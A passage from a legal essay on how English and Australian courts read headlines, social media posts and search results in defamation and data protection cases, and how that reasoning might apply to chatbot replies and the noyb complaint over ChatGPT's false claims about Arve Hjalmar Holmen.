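On 15 July 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed both of Swift's decisions. It revived Vince's claim and, as 5 Essex Chambers' *Mail Order Justice* (2026) notes, also gave him judgment without a trial, leaving only the damages to assess. Neither side knew of an earlier successful claim of this kind. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls, wrote the judgment, and Lady Justice Whipple and Warby agreed. Warby had refused Vince permission to appeal in the libel case.

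Vos thought Swift had been "rather too harsh" in finding an abuse of process, since Vince's solicitors had raised data protection in their first letter to the newspaper. He wrote that the "irresistible conclusion" for someone who looked only at the headline and photographs was that Vince was the sex pest. He took judicial notice that many readers go no further than headlines and pictures, meaning he accepted this as common knowledge without needing evidence.

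Lord Bridge had disregarded such readers in *Charleston*, but Vos could take them into account because the duty of fairness does not depend on finding a single meaning for a hypothetical reader. He did not say how many people the page had misled, though Vince's lawyers had put the number in the millions.

Vos still had to deal with *Charleston*. As a trial judge, Warby had twice said that the whole-publication rule applies to claims about *inaccurate* data, and Vos accepted that he would need good reasons to treat claims about *unfair* data differently. He found them in the Editors' Code of Practice, which the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) enforces against its member newspapers. Under section 12 of the Human Rights Act 1998, a court must have regard to any relevant privacy code before granting a remedy that might affect freedom of expression.

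Clause 1 of the Code requires newspapers to try to avoid printing "inaccurate, misleading or distorted information or images", and it applies to headlines that the text does not support. Vos reasoned that "misleading" must cover more than "inaccurate". So even if *Charleston* made the page accurate when read as a whole, the page could still be misleading, and he had no doubt that it was. He expressed no view on whether Warby had been right about accuracy.

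Because of the Code, Associated Newspapers also could not rely on the journalism exemption in data protection law. The exemption applies only if a publisher reasonably believes that publication is in the public interest, and the publisher must take the Code into account when forming that belief. Vos held that Associated Newspapers could never show such a reasonable belief for a misleading combination of headline and photographs. He was unimpressed by Gregory's explanation that Vince had been at a protest that day, which might justify a photograph of him but not one under that headline.

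Vos declined to set a general test of fairness. Vince had proposed asking whether he could reasonably have expected the processing, whose interests it served, and whether those interests outweighed his expectations. Vos found "modest support" for this, but thought fairness depends too much on context for a fixed test. He described assessing fairness as balancing the interests of the person, the controller and the public, while also considering how the data is used and whether the harm is proportionate. He said the media context and the Code had "very significantly affected" his decision.

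### Does the ruling undercut libel law?

Sutherland, in *Case Law*, argues that it does. He is a pupil barrister who worked at IPSO and later as Warby's judicial assistant. He sees *Charleston* and libel's one-year time limit as parts of a balance between reputation and free speech that the law has gradually worked out. He says claimants can now avoid both by relying on a "rather nebulous" duty of fairness. He also asks what happens to publishers outside IPSO, such as the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times*. Either courts will hold them to a code they never agreed to, or some newspapers will be free to print pages for which others must pay damages.

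Double, in *Vince v Associated Newspapers*, replies that the ruling corrects an unfairness that lawyers have long recognised. He was Vince's solicitor, so he is not neutral, but he can cite Lord Justice Rimer, who doubted in *Ajinomoto* that any modern court would invent the single meaning rule. Double thinks that people are even more likely to skim now that so much news is online. On uncertainty, he points out that judges already weigh long lists of factors in privacy cases without complaint. Courts have also taken the Editors' Code into account where the defendant was not an IPSO member.

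They disagree most sharply about IPSO, which had rejected Vince's complaint within a fortnight. Vos called that rejection irrelevant because IPSO had dealt only with inaccuracy. Sutherland says that IPSO would have considered the whole of Clause 1, including whether the page was misleading, and that it generally reads an article as a whole. In its letter, which Double quotes, IPSO called the headline not "inaccurate" and never used the word "misleading". But it also said that it had found no grounds to investigate a possible breach of Clause 1, which covers both. Sutherland seems to have the stronger argument on this point.

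Double has a stronger argument about another IPSO decision, on *The Sun*'s headline "Queen Backs Brexit". IPSO upheld the complaint about the headline and found no breach in the text, but Sutherland treats the decision as a ruling that the article as a whole was misleading. The decision still does not quite match Vince's case, because the text of the *Daily Mail* article did support its headline, since Labour had repaid a donor accused of sexual harassment. The fault was putting Vince's photograph under that headline. The Code's words about misleading images therefore support Vos's conclusion better than its words about headlines do.

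The result seems fair on the facts, since the newspaper could have avoided the harm by choosing a different picture, as its online staff did within the hour. Sutherland's worry about certainty is harder to dismiss, because editors cannot tell from the judgment how much a skimming reader must be able to learn from a page.

According to Double, Vince's claim has now settled, so the Supreme Court will not decide the matter in this case. Vos also left open whether a claimant must prove harm and whether compensation can cover distress or damage to reputation. Associated Newspapers conceded only that Vince suffered some financial loss. If later courts confine compensation to sums like £903.50, the ruling will threaten libel law much less than Sutherland fears.

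### Could the ruling reach a chatbot?

Elieli and Bishop (2026), in *Misleading publications*, expect the decision to matter well beyond newspapers, including to bloggers, influencers and podcasters, whose thumbnails, captions and previews may mislead people who never open the full item. Generated text can have the same structure. If someone asks a chatbot about a local councillor, the reply might open with the bold line "Councillor in fraud inquiry" and explain four paragraphs later that the inquiry concerns her predecessor. Libel law treats the ordinary reasonable reader as having read the whole reply, so the councillor probably has no libel claim. She might do better arguing that the reply used her personal data unfairly, because many people would read only the bold line.

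But Vos relied on the Editors' Code to avoid applying *Charleston*, and the Code does not bind AI developers. It is also unclear whether a court would have to consider the Code, because section 12 refers to privacy codes in cases about journalistic, literary or artistic material, and most chatbot replies are hard to describe that way. Without the Code, the councillor would need another reason for judging fairness by what casual readers see.

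She could find one in the general duty, because Article 5(1)(a) applies to every controller and the balance that Vos described does not depend on the press. A developer would also struggle to claim the journalism exemption, so it might be more exposed than a newspaper in that respect. But Vos's finding about skimming concerned newspaper readers. Someone who asks a model about a named person may read the answer more carefully than a newspaper reader reads page 12 of the *Daily Mail*, and a judge might want evidence that they skim it too.

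An English court could therefore extend the ruling to chatbots, but nothing in it requires that. The ruling would help only where one part of a reply corrects another. When a chatbot falsely says that someone committed a crime and nothing else in the reply contradicts it, the whole-publication rule is not an obstacle for that person, who can rely on the duty of accuracy instead.

### Accuracy and the Holmen complaint

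Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025), ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it used his full name and included details resembling those of his real life.

If Holmen had been the only person to see the reply, he would have had no libel claim in England, but data protection law does not require publication to anyone else. On 20 March 2025 the Austrian campaign group noyb complained on his behalf to Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) accuses OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, of breaching the duty of accuracy in the EU's GDPR. The group wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune its model (train it further)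 so that it stops producing inaccurate results.

OpenAI shows users a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In remarks reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, a lawyer for noyb argued that a company cannot spread false information and then add a small disclaimer that it may not be true. The argument has some force, because readers cannot tell from a general warning which sentence is wrong.

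ChatGPT no longer repeats the story about Holmen. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, noyb attributes this to the chatbot's ability to search the web. The model might still produce the story with search switched off, so the change does not show that OpenAI has corrected it. In an earlier noyb complaint about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI had said it could block certain prompts but could not correct the data.

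*Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) examines what the law could require instead. A website had published a made-up quotation from Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, about whether AI could replace the actor who played Hagrid in the *Harry Potter* films. The quotation was apparently generated by a language model, and the website also wrongly placed him at Cambridge. Binns and Lilian Edwards, a law professor, think data protection suits people in his position better than libel. They mostly want the falsehood to stop, and a regulator can pursue that without them paying for a lawsuit.

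Two rights follow from the duty of accuracy or support it. The right to rectification lets people have inaccurate data corrected, and the right to erasure lets them have data deleted in some circumstances. Both are easy to apply to a database, where a controller can find the entry and change it. A language model has no such entry, which has led to a dispute about whether it contains personal data.

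Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model does not contain personal data. On this view, a model breaks text into fragments such as "Mü" and "ller", and training turns these into numbers that reflect patterns of language and do not refer to anyone in particular. Binns and Edwards reply that OpenAI's models at the time kept "Müller" in one piece, and that a model represents a name differently depending on the words around it, often precisely enough to pick out one person. Encrypted files are also unreadable to a human, but they remain personal data for anyone who holds the key. Patterns of language can also carry information about a person. For example, if "2008 US Presidential Election winner" is usually followed by "Obama", a model that has learned this pattern contains information about Obama.

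They concede that the commissioner may be right about people with no presence online. A model might write that "Mia Müller has lied" only because similar names appeared near similar words in its training data. But a reply containing Holmen's full name and details of his life may be personal data whatever the model contains, so the concession matters less than it seems to for someone like him.

Even so, Jansen proposes in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that whether an invented statement in a model's reply is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. On that view, a regulator would have to ask how the text comes across to a reader, much as an English judge does in libel. When someone asks who a named person is, a reply that reports a murder conviction and a 21-year sentence looks factual.

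If personal data is wrong, the controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct it. Which steps are reasonable depends partly on what is technically possible. Binns and Edwards divide the options into those that control what users see and those that change the model.

The simplest measure is to filter a person's name. OpenAI apparently did this for Alexander Hanff, a privacy campaigner who had discovered that ChatGPT was generating false reports of his death. But a filter can miss other descriptions of the same person, and it also blocks true statements about them. Developers can instead give the model standing instructions or have it summarise documents from a trusted database, but it may not follow the instructions or may summarise the documents badly. None of these measures removes the false association from the model.

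Retraining the model without the offending text would do so, but at great expense. A cheaper method, *machine unlearning*, tries to remove the influence of particular documents from a finished model. In one experiment that Binns and Edwards describe, the best techniques greatly reduced the model's general performance over the first 0.8 million documents forgotten, but reduced it little further up to 3.3 million. They infer that hundreds of thousands of requests from individuals could seriously damage a model. In the first five years of the right to have search results removed, Google received about three million requests. Researchers have also found ways to locate and edit a single association, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, but each edit can affect other answers.

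Binns and Edwards therefore suggest that regulators weigh the harm to the person against the cost of a full correction, and accept approximate unlearning where nothing better is possible. That seems sensible for a wrong date of birth, but less so for a false claim that someone murdered a child, where even occasional repetition could be ruinous. Their December 2024 survey described research on both unlearning and editing as in its infancy, so a regulator deciding now should ask what developers can do today.

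It may also have to decide who is responsible. Binns and Edwards note that a company using ChatGPT in its own product might be a joint controller with OpenAI or a separate controller. Holmen used ChatGPT directly, so his complaint does not raise that question.

The Irish Data Protection Commission now leads the case. The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* explains that OpenAI set up an Irish company, which brought it under a system that makes one national regulator mainly responsible for a business operating across Europe. The Commission's decision would not bind an English court, though the duty of accuracy has the same wording in the EU and UK versions of the GDPR. In November 2026, twenty months after filing the complaint, noyb still listed it as pending. The last recorded step was an update from the Irish regulator on 30 June 2025.

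## Short posts, hints and opinions: McAlpine v Bercow, Stocker v Stocker and Vince v Tice

The whole-publication rule is easiest to apply to a newspaper page, where readers have the full text in front of them. A social media post may be a few words long and make little sense without the news or the other posts that prompted it. An English judge deciding what it means has to work out who would have read it, what they already knew and what else was on the screen. This context often also determines whether readers would take the post as a statement of fact or as an opinion.

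### McAlpine v Bercow (2013): an accusation in a question

On 2 November 2012 the BBC programme *Newsnight* broadcast an interview with a man who had suffered abuse as a boy in a Welsh care home. He mistakenly believed that one of his abusers was a leading Conservative politician from the Thatcher years, whom the BBC did not name. Two days later Sally Bercow, who was married to the Speaker of the House of Commons and had more than 56,000 followers on Twitter (now X), posted "Why is Lord McAlpine trending?" followed by the words "Innocent face" between asterisks. "Trending" meant that Twitter's software had listed his name among suddenly popular topics.

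McAlpine, a former deputy chairman of the Conservative Party, was innocent, and he sued. Bercow said that she had only asked a question and that it was as neutral as Twitter's own list. Tugendhat (2013), in *McAlpine v. Bercow*, held that the tweet meant McAlpine was a paedophile who was guilty of sexually abusing boys in care.

Tugendhat took the ordinary reasonable reader to be representative of Bercow's followers, because she had addressed them and not the general public. She often posted about politics, and he inferred that most of her followers were interested in politics too and knew the main points of the *Newsnight* story, including the controversy over the missing name. They did not need to remember McAlpine, who had stopped working for the party in 1990, to make the connection. His title suggested a public career, and nothing apart from the *Newsnight* story explained why people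 were discussing him that weekend. Readers would infer that he fitted the description of the unnamed abuser and that Bercow had provided "the last piece in the jigsaw".

Both sides agreed that "innocent face" was like a stage direction that told readers what expression to imagine. Bercow's barrister said the expression was deadpan. Tugendhat thought readers would take it as ironic, because someone who only wanted to know the answer would have had no sensible reason to add it. A question can carry a defamatory meaning if a reasonable reader would infer one from the context. Here the reader would infer that Bercow already knew the answer.

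In *Lewis* the newspapers had reported a police inquiry, and the House of Lords thought readers would not infer guilt from that. *Newsnight*, by contrast, had reported a victim's accusation. Under the repetition rule, Tugendhat J treated Bercow as having made that accusation herself and added McAlpine's name, so her tweet meant that he was guilty. The politician's reported denials did not make that meaning less serious.

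The most debatable step concerns what readers knew. Judges usually limit general knowledge to facts that practically everybody knows, and this story was two days old. Tugendhat protected his ruling with an alternative finding of a true innuendo, which would cover the smaller number of readers who knew that McAlpine had been a prominent politician. Judging a post by the knowledge of the writer's own followers is fair, since the writer is addressing them, but it means the same seven words might have been harmless on a gardening account. Inforrm reported that Bercow accepted the ruling and the parties settled.

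### Stocker v Stocker (2019): reading casual posts

A post can also mean less than a close reading of its words suggests. In December 2012 Nicola Stocker exchanged comments on Facebook with her former husband's new partner, whose Facebook friends could read them. She wrote that he had "tried to strangle" her. According to The Transparency Project's *Stocker v Stocker Facebook libel and dictionary deficiencies*, she also said that he had left red marks on her neck and had then been arrested. Ronald Stocker sued, claiming she had accused him of trying to kill her.

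The trial judge, Mr Justice Mitting, consulted dictionary definitions of "strangle" and agreed with Ronald Stocker. Doughty Street Chambers' *Imaginary readers and real victims* quotes the Supreme Court's account of the mistake. Mitting had assumed that "to try" means to try and fail. Stocker had succeeded in constricting his wife's throat, so Mitting took the words to mean that he had tried and failed to kill her. Lord Kerr replied that someone who says "I tried to regain my breath" does not mean that they never got it back.

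The Court of Appeal had excused the use of a dictionary as only a check. Fairclough (2019), in *New Judgment*, reports that the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and held that using definitions as the starting point was an error of law. Kerr wanted judges to remember how people write and read such posts. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *He tried to strangle me* (2019), he compared them to talk in a bar and said that readers scroll through quickly and form fleeting impressions. Such a reader would have understood that Ronald Stocker had grasped his wife by the throat and applied force to her neck. JMW's *'He tried to strangle me' Social Media and Defamation Law* explains that her defence of truth succeeded once the meaning was reduced to this.

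Quick reading can also hurt the writer, because readers may miss a qualification that would have made an allegation milder. A claimant's barrister later relied on *Stocker* when arguing that a tweet would come across as fact. But *Stocker* concerned only what the words meant. They were a statement of fact about something Ronald Stocker had done, and Nicola Stocker won because that statement was true.

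### How courts separate fact from opinion

The honest opinion defence, which covers only statements of opinion, can end a claim early. In *Bridgen v Hancock* (2026), one former Conservative MP sued another over a tweet about "anti-semitic" conspiracy theories. Hancock won on this defence without a trial, according to CMS's *Disagreement is not dishonesty*.

In *Vince v. Staines; Vince v. Tice*, Pepperall (2025) set out the tests judges now use, mostly from Nicklin's ruling in *Koutsogiannis*. An opinion is anything a reader could reasonably take to be a deduction, inference, conclusion, criticism, remark or observation. Readers must be able to recognise it as comment. The subject matter can help them do so, since people expect exaggeration in political argument, but a political setting does not turn an allegation of fact into an opinion.

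Some statements look like opinion but imply that a person has done something without indicating what. Judges call this *bare comment* and generally treat it as fact. In *Joseph v Spiller* (2010), Lord Phillips said that a critic who calls a barrister "a disgrace to his profession" should make clear whether he means, for example, that the barrister is dishonest with the court or that he wears dirty collars. But the critic no longer has to give enough detail for readers to judge whether the criticism is sound.

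Pepperall quotes two older judgments that explain why readers respond to bare comment in this way. In 1884, in a case that was not about libel, Lord Justice Bowen said that when one person knows the facts better than another, his opinion implies that he knows facts to justify it. In 1908 Lord Justice Fletcher Moulton said that if a writer mixes comment with report, readers will assume he has adequate grounds for the comment, even if the article does not give them.

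### Vince v Tice (2026): a comment on a quoted post

Dale Vince, the Labour donor in the *Daily Mail* case, gave an interview to Times Radio two days after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The interviewer asked whether a terrorist attack by Hamas was Palestine defending itself. Vince answered that "one man's freedom fighter is another man's terrorist". Later in the interview, he said he did not support what Hamas had done, according to 5RB's *Dale Vince opinion / meaning appeal dismissed* (2026).

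In March 2024 the political website Guido Fawkes stated in a headline that a Labour donor "says Hamas are 'Freedom Fighters'". It also posted a link to the article on X, with an autoplaying 16-second clip of the donor's interview. Richard Tice, deputy leader of Reform UK, quoted that post and wrote above it: "So major Labour donor is pro the murderous antisemitic Hamas ... Mmmm". Vince, the donor, sued both Tice and the website's editor, Paul Staines.

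Pepperall tried the preliminary issues in both claims together. He held that the article stated as fact that Vince believed, and had said, that Hamas were freedom fighters. Staines later settled for £9,995 and costs, and a statement in open court on Vince's behalf said that the allegation was false. Pepperall held that Tice's words meant that Vince supported Hamas, but that this was opinion. People often quote a post to comment on it, although they can also do so to add a new fact. The word "so" suggested a conclusion drawn from the material underneath, and the whole post read as an opinionated political reaction.

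On 1 July 2026 the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling on Tice's tweet. In *Vince v Tice*, Warby (2026) rejected the argument that a statement must be *obviously* an opinion, because that test would set the bar too high. He thought the tweet followed a familiar format, in which the writer shows readers what someone has said and then tells them what to think of it. In *Blake v Fox* (2023) he had held that tweets in this format calling the actor Laurence Fox a racist were opinion, and wrote that the word almost invites the question "why do you say that?"

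The decision protects people who quote false posts less than it may seem to. At the trial Vince's barrister had said that Tice had "done the damage" with his own words, so Pepperall classified only those words and used the quoted post and clip as context. On appeal Vince argued that Tice had also repeated Guido Fawkes's factual allegation by reproducing the post without qualification, and that the repetition rule made Tice responsible for it. Warby thought the argument tenable but refused to consider it because Vince had raised it too late. Another claimant could make it from the start, so someone who comments on a false post may have a defence for the comment but not for repeating the post.

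### Links and neighbouring posts

Only the linked article named Vince, not Tice's own words or the quoted post. His lawyers argued that there had been two publications, one to people who read the tweet alone and one to people who also opened the article. Warby called this approach novel and hard to reconcile with *Charleston*, where the House of Lords had refused to divide readers into groups. Conventionally, the court asks whether the ordinary reasonable reader would have opened the link, and treats the article as part of what that reader read only if so. The courts did not have to decide the point, because nobody argued at the trial that the article changed the tweet's meaning, and Tice accepted that readers acquainted with Vince would recognise him.

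In *Monroe v Hopkins* (2017) Warby held that other tweets count as context if they are so closely connected, for example by time or content, that the reader probably had them in view or in mind. Nicklin considered links in *Falter v Atzmon*, the 2018 case about the blog post and the television interview, and again in *Poulter*, where he noted that people are more likely to follow a link if they are interested in the story or do not already know it. But those factors vary from person to person. A court can more safely assume that the hypothetical reader follows a link when the text tells them to, or when they cannot understand the text without it.

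| Surrounding material | Would the reader have taken it in? | Case |
|---|---|---|
| A quoted post and clip displayed under the comment | Yes, as context for the comment | *Vince v Tice* |
| A link in a tweet that says only "X is a liar" | Almost certainly, because the tweet makes no sense without it | *Falter* |
| Dozens of links in a very long article | Not all of them | *Falter* |
| A link at the end of a complete article, with no encouragement to follow it | No | *Poulter* |
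| A major news story that the writer's followers would know | Yes | *McAlpine v Bercow* |

### Ngo v Guardian (2025): a label without the facts

In March 2025 *The Observer* reviewed an album by Mumford and Sons. The reviewer mentioned that the band's banjo player had left after an outcry over his praise for "'alt-right' agitator Andy Ngo". Ngo, an American journalist living in Britain, sued over the description. In *Andy Ngo v Guardian News & Media Limited*, the deputy judge, Guy Vassall-Adams, held that the description meant Ngo actively promotes far-right beliefs, and that it was a statement of fact.

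He reasoned that "agitator" described what Ngo does, and not only what he believes. He also found that the review gave no indication of what Ngo had said or done to earn the label, so even if readers recognised it as an opinion, it was bare comment. The *Guardian*'s publisher, which owned *The Observer* at the time, relied on *Kemsley v Foot*, an old case about the headline "Lower than Kemsley". The article under that headline attacked a rival's newspapers and gave no facts about Lord Kemsley's, but the public knew which newspapers he ran and could tell what the writer was criticising. Vassall-Adams replied that most people had never heard of Ngo. He accepted that the same label might be an opinion if the writer had connected it to a famous event that Ngo took part in, or to a website where he published his views.

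Tice's description of Vince was at least as harsh, but his readers could watch the clip he was reacting to. *The Observer*'s readers came across the label in passing, in an article about music, and could only assume that the reviewer had grounds for it. *Alt-Right Agitator*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, points out that the hypothetical reader in *Ngo* knows what "alt-right" implies but nothing about Ngo's activities, which a lay person may find odd. This is less odd than it sounds, because many people know a political term without knowing everyone writers apply it to.

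The reasoning about "agitator" is less convincing, because whether someone is agitating or merely arguing is partly a judgement. The ruling may be overturned. Tobitt (2026), in *Guardian to appeal ruling which said 'alt right' description is defamatory*, reported in March that the Court of Appeal had given permission to appeal and thought the challenge to the finding of fact had a realistic prospect of success.

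### Hemming v Poulton (2025): tone and distance

Tone can change how serious a repeated allegation is. In the YouTube video behind *Hemming v Poulton*, the journalist Sonia Poulton discussed a woman's allegation of a serious crime, which she linked to John Hemming, a former MP. According to Casemine's *Hemming v Poulton [2025] EWCA Civ 1494*, she was more measured about him than about others she discussed. She said she was not accusing him of anything and did not know whether the story was true. The trial judge found that the video meant only that there were grounds to investigate him, the lowest of the three Chase levels.

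The Court of Appeal agreed. Warby described the repetition rule and the principle of bane and antidote as primarily "descriptive rather than prescriptive", tools for predicting how a reader would respond. Tugendhat had applied the repetition rule more strictly in *McAlpine v Bercow*. The result there would probably be the same today, because Bercow had also used her "innocent face" to profess not to know the truth, and readers would not have believed her.

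The Court of Appeal held that Poulton's cautious allegation, that there were grounds to investigate Hemming, was a statement of fact rather than opinion. Words such as "alleged" can therefore reduce what a defendant has to prove without making the honest opinion defence available. A single post can also contain both fact and opinion. In a second publication, Poulton had suggested that Hemming took part in improper pressure on the authorities to charge her with an offence. The court treated this as mainly factual, with only evaluative words such as "improper" counting as opinion.

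### A chatbot's answer to a direct question

Suppose someone asks a chatbot who a charity director called Marsh is, and it replies: "Marsh ran a housing charity until 2021, when the trustees dismissed her for falsifying expenses." The sentence is false. It has no "so" to mark a conclusion and no quoted material to comment on. The user asked because they did not know the answer, so Bowen's observation applies, and they will suppose that the reply is based on facts they have not seen. On the existing cases, an English judge would very probably treat the sentence as a statement of fact.

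*Stocker* gives a developer only weak support for arguing that a chat window is a casual medium too, because people in casual conversation talk loosely about their own lives, while this reply reads like an entry in a reference book. Even if the comparison held, *Stocker* would help the developer argue for a milder meaning, and this reply does not have one.

More evaluative wording would not necessarily help. "Marsh is a disgraced charity director" is close to bare comment, since it implies that she did something without indicating what. If the reply set out a tribunal's findings and then added "so her conduct looks dishonest", that conclusion would resemble Tice's tweet and could well be opinion. But the account of the findings would still be a statement of fact, and the honest opinion defence would not cover it if the chatbot had invented them. The defence also fails if the defendant did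 not hold the opinion, which raises a problem for text that no person wrote.

Many chatbots link to their sources. If the linked article says that the trustees cleared Marsh, the developer would want the court to read it with the reply, as an antidote. Nicklin's reasoning in *Poulter* suggests that this argument would often fail. The reply makes sense on its own and does not tell the user to open the article, so the ordinary reasonable reader probably would not open it. The developer would have a much better argument if the reply displayed the relevant passage, as Tice's tweet displayed the clip.

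The user's question is part of the context. If the user asks whether the trustees dismissed Marsh for fraud and the chatbot replies "Yes", it has made the whole allegation in one word. A refusal can also be damaging. If the user asks only where Marsh works and the chatbot replies that it cannot discuss the fraud allegations against her, the reader will infer that such allegations exist, and may infer that there are grounds to investigate them, even though the chatbot has not stated that she did anything wrong.

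## Trkulja v Google (2018): words and pictures put together by a search engine

The night editor of the *Daily Mail* chose to print Dale Vince's photographs under a headline about another man, but a search engine can produce a similar page without anyone choosing it. Software finds, ranks and displays the words and pictures in about half a second, and the person searching may be the first person to see them together. Courts in Australia and England have had to decide what such pages mean and who is responsible for them. Their rulings are the closest pre-chatbot precedents for generated text.

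### What the pages showed

Milorad Trkulja, also known as Michael, was shot in the back in 2004. According to The Next Web's *Man wins right to sue Google over search results* (2018), he believes that photographs from that time led Google to associate him with Melbourne's criminal underworld. In 2012 he won A$200,000 from Google over search results that made this connection, and A$225,000 from Yahoo in a similar claim (Castelan, *Case Law, Australia, Trkulja v Google LLC, The return of Trkulja*, 2018). That December he complained to Google about further results. Google blocked some of them but declined to remove his picture from other image searches, and he sued again.

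*Trkulja v Google LLC* (Kiefel, Bell and colleagues, 2018) describes the 27 pages Trkulja relied on. Most showed image results for searches such as "melbourne criminal underworld photos", with his face among those of convicted criminals. Some also included pictures of Marlon Brando as the Godfather, a former chief commissioner of police, a crime reporter or a tram.

Other pages showed *autocomplete*, which suggests ways to finish a search as the user types. After "michael trk", Google offered "michael trkulja criminal" and "michael trkulja underworld", among other phrases. Trkulja alleged that the pages meant he was a hardened criminal and an associate of notorious killers. On the image pages, that meaning depended mostly on the photographs shown alongside his.

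### Why the Court of Appeal saw no accusation

Google asked the courts of Victoria to dismiss the claim before trial, arguing that it had no real prospect of success. The first judge, McDonald, refused. One page showed Trkulja in a row with three convicted criminals, and McDonald thought a reasonable user might well assume that Trkulja was one too.

The Victorian Court of Appeal disagreed and ended the case. It asked how an ordinary reasonable user of a search engine would understand the pages. In its view, such a user would know from the speed and number of the results that no person could have selected them. The user would also wonder how pictures of Brando and a tram among the "criminals" related to the search, and would realise that the results did not reflect the meaning of the search phrase as a whole. The court also thought that a ruling for Trkulja would make the list of people potentially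 defamed "both large and diverse".

The court dismissed the autocomplete suggestions partly because of Google's evidence that a user's previous searches strongly influence them. Several pages also mentioned Trkulja's earlier lawsuits. The court thought these references told readers that he had successfully sued over the allegation, rather than repeating it.

### Why the High Court disagreed

In June 2018 the five judges of the High Court, Australia's highest court, unanimously restored the claim. They reasoned that someone who searches for criminals will expect the results to have some connection with criminals, most obviously that the people pictured, or at least some of them, are criminals.

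Brando's presence did not help Google much. Readers would recognise him and know why a film star appeared there, but most would not recognise Trkulja. Seeing an unfamiliar face among notorious ones, they might infer that he was there for the same reason as the others.

The High Court also doubted that the references to earlier lawsuits were much of an antidote. The *snippets*, the short extracts that Google shows with each link, gave little detail about those cases and did not make clear whether the allegations were false. One page reproduced an online post that called Trkulja a former hitman and ended with the word "Streisand'd". The Court of Appeal took this as a reference to the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress information draws attention to it. The High Court said that nobody had suggested an ordinary reader would know the word, and that finding it in Wikipedia did not show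 that such a reader would.

The judges thought that the long list of people who might sue did not make the reasoning unsound. In their view, it meant only that a search company's liability might depend more on *innocent dissemination* than on what its pages meant. This defence protects those who distribute a libel without knowing or having reason to know of it.

The High Court decided only that a jury could reasonably find that Google had defamed Trkulja. At this stage, an Australian court considers the most damaging meaning that reasonable people could find. An English judge fixing the single meaning could accept everything the High Court said about the photographs and still find a milder meaning than guilt, perhaps that there were grounds to suspect Trkulja of involvement in crime.

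### How much users know about the software

The two courts differed most over what the ordinary reasonable user knows. The Court of Appeal thought this user understood fairly well how a search engine works. The High Court accepted that users expect some connection between a search and its results, but would not assume more without evidence tested at trial. People's understanding of where results come from and how far Google contributes to them "may vary significantly".

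The judges left open whether a court should take some midpoint in that range. They suggested that the answer might depend on evidence about what users know, and that a court might need to consider first-time and experienced users separately.

The court contrasted the search results for Trkulja with the advertisements in *Google v ACCC*, a 2013 case about misleading conduct. Those advertisements appeared under the heading "Sponsored Links" and displayed the advertiser's web address, so users could see that the claims came from the advertiser. There was no evidence that an ordinary user looking at the results for Trkulja would have realised that Google contributed nothing to the combination of words and pictures.

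An English court could rely only on common knowledge, so it would find the suggestion about evidence hard to adopt. Treating new and experienced users as separate audiences would also conflict with *Charleston*.

Most people probably know by now that software chooses the photographs in Google's results. But that helps Google less than the Court of Appeal supposed, because users who know this can still trust the software to choose well. People use search engines because the results are usually relevant. Trkulja would be protected if users knew, more specifically, that his face can appear in these results merely because the same web page contains the word "underworld". A similar question, whether readers know that chatbots make things up, arose in the American case *Walters v OpenAI*.

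### Designtechnica: an English judge finds no publisher

Even if the pages defamed Trkulja, he had to show that Google had published them. The High Court left that question for trial but thought it strongly arguable that Google was a publisher, because it intentionally took part in communicating the results. Under Australian law any degree of participation makes someone a publisher, and a defendant who played only a small part has to rely on a defence.

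Nine years earlier, the English judge Eady (2009) had taken a very different approach in *Metropolitan International Schools Limited v Designtechnica Corporation*. People had posted angrily on an American web forum about a distance-learning company's courses. A Google search for the course name "Train2Game" showed the title of one discussion, "Train2Game new SCAM for Scheidegger", as the third and fourth results. The company, which had formerly used the name Scheidegger, sued Google, but Eady held that Google had not published the words in the search results.

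Eady started from *Bunt v Tilley*, his earlier ruling on internet service providers, where he had held that a publisher must be knowingly involved in publishing the words. That requires some awareness, or at least "an assumption of general responsibility" of the kind an editor has. No Google employee takes part in a search, and the user chooses the search terms. Eady therefore regarded Google as a mere facilitator, which had helped users find the words but had not caused them to appear in any meaningful sense.

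Eady then tested this against the example of a library catalogue. Its compilers are not responsible for what the books contain, but they may be liable under the repetition rule if they make an entry more informative by quoting an allegation of corruption from one of the books. A snippet looks much more like an entry with such a quotation. Eady distinguished it because a human compiler would at some point have chosen the quotation, whereas "web-crawling 'robots'" had produced the snippet.

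The company had also complained to Google, but Eady did not think this made Google a publisher. A website's operator can delete a post, whereas Google could block particular web addresses, as it had done on its British site, but the same words could still appear at another address. Filtering by words would have removed a great deal of lawful material. In a test search for "train", "game" and "scam", only one of the first ten results concerned the company. Eady thought the effective remedy was against the forum, which could remove the words.

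His reasoning about robots is the weakest part of the judgment. Google built its software to display extracts from other people's pages, so an extract on the screen is what Google intended, even if nobody at Google had read it. A newspaper's owner is likewise liable for articles he has not read. The practical argument about blocking words is stronger, though it seems to concern more what a company should have to do after a complaint than whether it published anything.

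The ruling also left a gap in liability. SCL's *Internet Libel* describes a claim against the BBC over a Google snippet drawn from one of its web pages. The claimant's lawyer argued that the claimant must be able to sue the BBC, since Google was not liable for snippets. The judge rejected this argument because she thought it would be unjust to hold the original publisher responsible for an allegation that its page had not made, and that arose, for example, because the snippet took words out of context. If both rulings are right, nobody is responsible for a defamatory meaning that the software itself creates.

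### Tamiz v Google: what changes after a complaint

Binns and Edwards call *Designtechnica* a "questionable precedent" even for search engines. They reject the idea that algorithms act unforeseeably on their own, which they call the "automation fallacy", because companies program and tune them for commercial ends. Canadian courts have followed *Designtechnica*, but Australian courts have not. The Canadian law firm Deeth Williams Wall reports that in *Duffy v Google* an Australian court held Google responsible for search results and autocomplete text once it knew of them and had a reasonable time to remove them.

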